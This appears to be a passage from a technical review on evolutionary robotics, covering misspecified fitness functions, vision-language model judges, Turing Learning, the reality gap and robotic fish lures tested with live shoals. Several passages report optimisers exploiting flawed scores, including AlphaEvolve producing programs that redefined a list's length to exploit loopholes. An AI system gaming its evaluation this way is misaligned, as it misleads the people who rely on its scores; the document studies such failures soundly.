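The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both received about as much reward as the trained controllers. This is direct evidence of misspecification, because the supplied reward function gives high reward to the wrong behaviour even when no search produced it. Only two raters took part, and both were study authors, but the rewards for the handwritten controllers don't depend on their judgement.

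Some failures were not visible on video. In a task that involved scratching a patient's itch, one controller scored well, but force sensors in the simulation recorded it at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The raters' judgements of whether a task was complete also matched the benchmark much less closely for assistive and humanoid tasks than for simple manipulation.

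### The judge as a new proxy

A vision-language model that scores behaviour supplies F as well as helping to write R, so any bias in its scores becomes part of the goal. *PhySA* (2026) tested four such models on clips of humanoid movement and found that all four tended to score jerkier movement higher for appearance, with an average correlation of 0.66. Maximising these scores would push a search towards flailing. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording the task can also change the reward for identical movement.

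*ZapGPT* (2025) uses this kind of judge directly as the fitness function. It evolves a network that moves simulated agents according to a written prompt, and a vision-language model rates the final picture. Researchers therefore don't have to write a formula for "form a cluster". But because the model rates only the final picture, agents that crash into one another on the way get the same score as agents that gather smoothly, if they end up in the same places.

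Some designers check the score for faults before training starts. The designers of AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs, had an AI critic check each new set-up for known loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that the critic caught common loopholes, but new exploits still emerged regularly during evolution. In one case, the system created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

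Other checks use examples of behaviour. The CARD system tests whether a proposed reward ranks recorded successes above recorded failures. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) has language models propose rules for how a four-legged robot should move, then discards the rules that expert movement consistently breaks in recordings. This is much like scoring a controller that already works. It cannot reveal a missing rule, because a robot that flails may satisfy every rule that the expert satisfies.

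## How can one tell whether the evolved behaviour is the intended one?

A high fitness score alone is weak evidence that an evolved robot does what the designer wanted, because the search would have found a high-scoring controller even if the fitness function measured the wrong thing.

Suppose that one controller in 1,000 exploits an error in the score. A designer who tries ten controllers will probably never see one. A run of 18,000 tests would find about 18 even if it picked controllers at random, and selection would then copy them because they score well. A larger search therefore finds more faults in the fitness function as well as better controllers.

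The earlier test for telling a wrong goal from a failed search was to score a controller that already works. That test doesn't avoid this problem, because someone first has to judge that the controller works, using evidence other than the score.

### Watching the robot

The easiest check is to watch the robot. A person looking at its path can notice unexpected behaviour, such as the small circles left by the group-following robot, that a formula doesn't measure because its author didn't anticipate it.

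Researchers have proposed thousands of models of how fish and birds move in groups, and the simulations often match real groups in overall statistics such as how orderly the group is. In *A Turing test for collective motion* (2015), Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter asked people to tell the movements of real fish from those of simulated fish. Li, Gauci and Groß report in *Turing learning* (2016) that people could tell them apart by watching, even though the simulation agreed with the real fish on the measures chosen beforehand.

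Viewers can also misjudge which behaviour is real. Webster and Amos (2020), in *A Turing test for crowds*, showed films of real and simulated human crowds to student volunteers, 384 in one study and 156 in another. When the films ran side by side, the volunteers reliably told them apart but could not say which was real. When they saw one film at a time, they did no better than guessing. Webster and Amos found that untrained people have an idealised picture of how crowds move, which doesn't match real crowds. Similarly, a viewer who expects zebrafish to swim in a neat school might mistake a tidier simulation for the real fish.

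Asking viewers whether two sets of recordings differ is therefore safer than asking which looks more natural. Someone guessing between two clips gets at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so even a short test can reveal a clear difference. If viewers find no difference, the evidence is weaker, because they may not have known what to look for.

### Classifiers in place of viewers

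Nobody can watch 60,000 half-hour simulations. Li and colleagues developed a method, Turing Learning, in which computer programs take over the watching. It evolves two populations against each other. One contains models, which imitate some behaviour, and the other contains classifiers, which label a recording as genuine or counterfeit. A model's score is the share of classifiers that it fools. A classifier's score is

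½ × (share of genuine recordings it recognises + share of imitations it recognises)

so a classifier that labels everything genuine gets only 0.5. Nobody has to define what resemblance consists of. Goodfellow and colleagues independently arrived at the same idea in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images.

Li and colleagues tested the method on behaviour whose rules they already knew. Each simulated robot had a sensor that detected only whether another robot was straight ahead. When the sensor detected no robot, the wheels ran at −0.7 and −1.0 (−1 is full speed in reverse), and the robot reversed in a circle. When it detected one, the wheels ran at 1.0 and −1.0, and the robot spun on the spot. Robots that all follow this rule gather into a cluster. Li and colleagues placed ten of them with an eleventh robot, the replica, which ran the models one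 at a time. The classifiers were small neural networks whose only input was one robot's speed and turning rate, received ten times a second for ten seconds.

After 1,000 generations, the best models from 30 runs recovered the four wheel speeds with average errors of 0.01, 0.01, 0.07 and 0.06. The method also worked with physical robots in runs of about five hours. Eight of these robots followed the original rule and two were replicas. When 40 physical robots used a rule built from the median results, they gathered much as the originals did.

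For comparison, Li and colleagues evolved models with an ordinary fitness function, which added up the squared differences between the replica's speeds and those of the other robots at each moment. It sounds reasonable, but they proved that the correct rule doesn't get the best score. The replica and the other robots detect one another at different times, so even a perfect copy often spins while the others circle. If X is the replica's wheel speed, Y is another robot's, and the two are independent, the expected squared difference is

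E[(X − Y)²] = Var(X) + Var(Y) + (E[X] − E[Y])²

A perfect copy has the same mean and variance as the original, so its expected error is 2 × Var(Y). A robot that always drives at the average speed has no variance, so its expected error is Var(Y), half as much. In the gathering task, the robots detected nothing 91.2% of the time, so the left wheel's average speed was −0.7 × 0.912 + 1.0 × 0.088, or about −0.55. Evolution with this fitness function produced robots whose left wheel ran at about −0.54, whatever the sensor detected.

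This is a proven case of misspecification. The zebrafish team's biomimetism score doesn't have this particular fault because it compares histograms of a whole half-hour, in which a robot moving at constant speed would fill only one speed bin.

A classifier is a proxy too, and a model can pass its test without behaving like the original. Li and colleagues tried their classifiers on 14,641 models spread evenly over the possible wheel speeds. For most of the run, the classifiers with the highest scores were only 62% to 80% accurate. Most of the evolving models were very similar by then, so selection favoured classifiers that specialised in them and did worse on everything else. The populations also contained classifiers that were more than 95% accurate, but Li and colleagues could identify them only through this extra test.

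Li and colleagues also mention that a picture can be evolved to look random yet be confidently labelled a guitar by a well-trained image classifier. They reply that their own classifiers can adapt to such tricks because they keep evolving. The classifiers stop evolving when the run ends, so a designer who then uses the last one as a fixed fitness function is relying on an ordinary proxy again.

A classifier also can't detect differences in information it doesn't receive. It receives speeds in order, so it could detect a fish that keeps turning through a whole circle, which the zebrafish histograms don't show. But if it received only speed and turning rate, it would have no direct information about the distance to the other fish. Li and colleagues had not yet studied shoals of fish, though they planned to, and their rules had only four or six numbers. When they used neural networks with 7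 to 47 weights as models, the larger networks gave worse results. The August zebrafish network had about 2,000 weights.

### Measures kept out of the score

A designer can also measure something the search never used. If the robot matches the real animal on that measure too, the match is unlikely to come from exploiting the score. Ramos and colleagues had evidence of this kind when their robots aligned as they flocked, without any reward for alignment. The check is only useful if the extra measure doesn't follow from those already in the score. For instance, average speed adds no evidence when the score already compares the whole distribution of speeds.

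Papaspyros and colleagues found a difference in this way in their study of rummy-nose tetras. They used a neural network that had learned from recordings of pairs of fish. On six histograms, its simulated pairs differed from real pairs by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.10 between random halves of the real recordings. The team also calculated how long a fish keeps the same angle to the wall:

C(t) = average of cos[θ(t₀ + t) − θ(t₀)]

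Here θ is the fish's heading relative to the wall, and the average covers all starting times t₀. C is 1 if the fish always keeps its angle, and it falls to 0 when the present angle doesn't help predict the angle t seconds later. Real and simulated pairs looked fairly similar in the histograms, but C differed. For real pairs, C was still about 0.35 after 30 seconds. For simulated pairs, it had dropped to about 0 after 15 seconds because they swam further from the wall and varied their heading more.

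Once a designer adds such a measure to the fitness function, it stops being an independent check. This happened to polarisation when Cazenille and colleagues added it to discourage loops. A designer therefore needs to hold some measures back until the search is over.

### Changing the conditions

Researchers in evolutionary robotics usually test controllers in one or a few environments, so good results there don't guarantee good results elsewhere, as Pinville, Koos and colleagues point out in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*. They distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with conditions close to the original ones, from a broader ability to generalise. Felt and Koonce's flock drifted apart after a fairly mild change, which was running the simulation for longer.

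For the zebrafish robot, a designer could evolve controllers on the recordings of eight groups, evaluate them on the other two, and repeat this with different pairs left out. A harder test would change the size of the group. Li and colleagues did this with the wheeled robots, because small differences between individuals can lead to very different results in a large swarm. They ran each of their 30 inferred rules on 50 simulated robots at once. All 30 swarms gathered, and none clustered significantly more or less tightly than the original. For a second behaviour, in which robots push objects together, 26 of the 30 rules passed.

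The tetra study also included a change of conditions. The network had learned from fish in a tank of the same size but a different material, under slightly different lighting. When Papaspyros and colleagues retrained it on recordings from the new tank, its average distance from the real fish fell from 0.13 to 0.08, so some of the earlier mismatch probably came from the change of tank. The new distance is lower than the 0.10 between halves of the real data, but this doesn't make the simulated fish more realistic than real ones, because the team compared the retrained network with the same recordings it had learned from. Each half of the real data also contained only about seven experiments, so the halves differed more by chance.

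### The simulator as a second proxy

When a designer evolves robots in simulation, selection can exploit errors in the simulator as well as in the fitness function. According to *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013), most engineers know roughly where their simulations are unreliable and avoid depending on those parts. Nothing makes an optimisation algorithm do the same.

One experiment measured the reality gap with a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. Its fitness was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 millimetres on the physical robot. The standard deviation on the physical robot was 425 millimetres, so some controllers transferred far better than others.

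Mouret and colleagues had only two numbers to vary, so they could map the fitness landscape twice, using 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the physical robot. The simulated landscape had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. Controllers in one corner scored very well in simulation and very badly in reality. In another region, controllers covered more than 900 millimetres in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was accurate enough there, but the fitness function did not favour that region over the others.

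Koos, Mouret and Doncieux had introduced a way to favour such regions in 2012, which they called the transferability approach. The version used here works like this:

1. The computer evolves controllers in simulation with two objectives, the distance covered and an estimate of how closely the simulation matches reality for that controller.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers run one controller on the physical robot, the one that differs most from the rest of the population.
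3. They compare the robot's real path with its simulated path. A large difference means that the controller transfers badly.
4. The computer uses these few results to estimate the mismatch for all the other controllers, giving more weight to tested controllers that behaved similarly in simulation.
5. At the end, the designer sets a minimum for transferability and picks the controller above it that goes furthest in simulation.

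Suppose an untested controller is 1 unit away from a tested one with a mismatch of 0.1 and 3 units away from another with a mismatch of 0.9. If the weight of each test is 1 divided by its distance, the untested controller's estimated mismatch is (0.1 + 0.9/3) / (1 + 1/3), or 0.3.

Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting how far the real robot will walk is harder than predicting where the simulator fails, because the computer would have to work out the physics of a walking robot from a handful of tests. It can often detect the simulator's failures from much simpler signs. For example, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high off the ground, so a controller that sends the body above a certain height probably won't transfer to the real robot.

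With about ten tests on the physical robot, this approach found gaits that covered almost the same distance in simulation and in reality. On the physical robot, they went further than gaits from any other method in the comparison, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 tests. They fell short of the best possible gaits, which covered about 1,500 millimetres. The method is a goal refiner because it accepts a lower simulated score in return for a reliable prediction.

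A robot can behave much the same in simulation and in reality without behaving as intended. Floreano and Urzelai's dancing robot would transfer perfectly if it danced on the laboratory floor just as it had in the simulator.

### A robot in a ring with five zebrafish

The most direct test of a robot meant to pass as a fish is how real fish respond to it. In *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019) put a magnetically driven zebrafish lure into a ring-shaped corridor 10 centimetres wide and 58 centimetres in outer diameter. The fish could only swim clockwise or anticlockwise, which made their collective decisions easy to record.

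The team tried three hand-designed models:

- The follower headed for the spot where the fish were most densely packed.
- The despotic model always swam clockwise.
- The feedback-initiative model usually adopted the direction of nearby fish, with closer ones counting for more, but sometimes chose the opposite direction.

The third model made a decision every quarter of a second. Its probability of going along with the others, if any were in range, was

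P = 0.95 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)⁴)

where n is the number of fish ahead of it or level with it. With one such fish, the robot went along 89% of the time, and with two, 94%. If all the fish in range were behind it, P was zero, so it always chose the opposite direction to theirs. This imitates the tendency of a zebrafish at the front of a group to turn back, which may make the others turn too.

The team ran ten half-hour trials of each model with the robot and five fish, and ten further trials with six fish and no robot. They measured the angle between two individuals as seen from the centre of the ring, averaged over all pairs. They also counted collective U-turns, in which most of the group changes direction, and recorded how often the robot was the most successful member at starting them.

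| Group | Average angle between individuals | U-turns per minute | Trials in which the robot was the most successful initiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fish | 35° | 12.4 | no robot |
| Five fish and the follower | 65° | 8.3 | 2 of 10 |
| Five fish and the despotic robot | 59° | 7.9 | not applicable |
| Five fish and the feedback-initiative robot | 51° | 11.9 | 7 of 10 |

The follower and the despotic robot differed significantly from the fish-only groups in both spacing and U-turns. The feedback-initiative robot didn't differ significantly in either, and its U-turn rate was very close to that of the fish-only groups (p > 0.99). The evidence on spacing is less clear, because the paper describes this robot's groups as significantly closer together than the other two kinds of mixed group but reports p-values of 0.22 and 0.53, which don't support that.

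Another reason for caution is that the feedback-initiative robot's 51° is about what one would expect if the fish had ignored it, according to a rough calculation. Six individuals form 15 pairs, and the robot is in five of them. If the five fish stayed as close as in the fish-only trials and the robot's position had nothing to do with theirs, the fish pairs would average 35° and the robot's pairs 90°, or 53° overall. The U-turns are better evidence that the fish responded to the robot.

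The same calculation makes the follower's result look worse. Even if the robot's position had been random, the fish would have had to average about 52° from one another to bring the overall figure to 65°, so the robot seems to have scattered the group it was supposed to stay with.

To measure influence, the team calculated transfer entropy, which is the amount that one individual's recent movements help to predict another's next move. In simplified form it is

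T = Σ p(y′, y, x) × log[p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y)]

where x is the recent directions of the first individual, y is the present direction of the second, and y′ is its next direction. If x doesn't help, the two probabilities inside the logarithm are equal and T is 0. A robot that always swims clockwise gives no such help, because its direction never changes.

Fish-only groups had the highest transfer entropy overall. It was significantly lower in groups with the follower (p < 0.01) or the despotic robot (p < 0.0001), but not in groups with the feedback-initiative robot (p ≈ 0.59). The follower also significantly changed how much the fish influenced one another, while the feedback-initiative robot did not (p ≈ 0.93). However, the fish influenced the feedback-initiative robot significantly less than they influenced a real fish (p < 0.05). With only ten trials per condition, finding no significant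 difference is weak evidence that two conditions are alike.

The team concluded that a robot has to influence the group as well as respond to it. The feedback-initiative robot may have led too much. It behaved more like an unusually influential zebrafish than a typical one, coming first in seven out of ten trials. If all six members of a group were equally good at starting U-turns, each would come first in about one trial in six.

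These results count against the idea that a robot can join a shoal just by staying near it. Unlike the recorded companions of the evolved group-follower, live fish can move away. But the experiment doesn't prove that the evolved follower would fail, since all three models were designed by hand. The follower in the ring also moved by a different rule from the evolved one, and the team suspected that its movements were too aggressive for the fish.

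A trial with live animals tests the lure and the controller together. *The Logic of Interactive Biorobotics* describes an experiment by Ruberto and colleagues in which zebrafish were attracted to a realistic replica that moved in three dimensions. The fish lost interest when the researchers changed either its appearance or its motion. So fish may avoid a robot because of how it looks, even if its controller is good.

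### A learned model beside a live fish

To separate these causes, Papaspyros and colleagues compared three kinds of tetra pair in their later study: two real fish, two simulated fish, and one real fish with a lure. The original version of their network, trained before the change of tank, controlled the lure for about 11 hours of trials. It used the positions and velocities of the fish and the lure over five time steps to set the lure's next acceleration.

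| Comparison | Average distance over six histograms |
|---|---|
| Random halves of the real-fish recordings | 0.10 |
| Two real fish and two simulated fish | 0.13 |
| Two simulated fish and a fish with the lure | 0.11 |
| Two real fish and a fish with the lure | 0.20 |

The team calls the total mismatch the biomimicry gap. The term extends the reality gap to robots that interact with animals, and the mismatch comes from errors in the model, the robot's physical limits, and a lure that doesn't look quite right. The distance of 0.13 comes from the model alone. The increase to 0.20 must come from the robot, the lure and the fish's response to them, though this comparison can't separate those causes.

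The lure matched real fish least well in alignment. The headings of two real fish differed by 27° on average, while those of a fish and the lure differed by 59°. Mixed pairs also swam about 20% more slowly than pairs of real fish and stayed slightly further apart. But the live fish followed the lure more often than the lure followed the fish, so the robot did more than follow. As with the zebrafish histograms, figures for the whole group can make the robot's behaviour look closer to that of real fish than it is. The standard deviation of heading relative to the wall was 43° for the lure, 33° for its live companion and 22° in pairs of real fish.

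Papaspyros and colleagues could not test the retrained network on the robot, because the training data came from the same series of experiments. It is therefore unknown whether the network's better results in simulation would also make the lure behave more like a real fish. The network was trained on recordings, not evolved, so the study, like the one from 2019, did not test the evolved zebrafish controllers.

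Such trials are still uncommon. *Swimming with robots* (Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues, 2026) found 292 papers that used a robot to answer a question about fish biology. The robot adjusted its movements to what was happening around it in only 68 of them. Even among the 103 papers on interactions between robots and fish, the share was 31%. Experiments with a robot that repeats a fixed movement can show how fish react to it, but not whether a controller responds to fish as another fish would.
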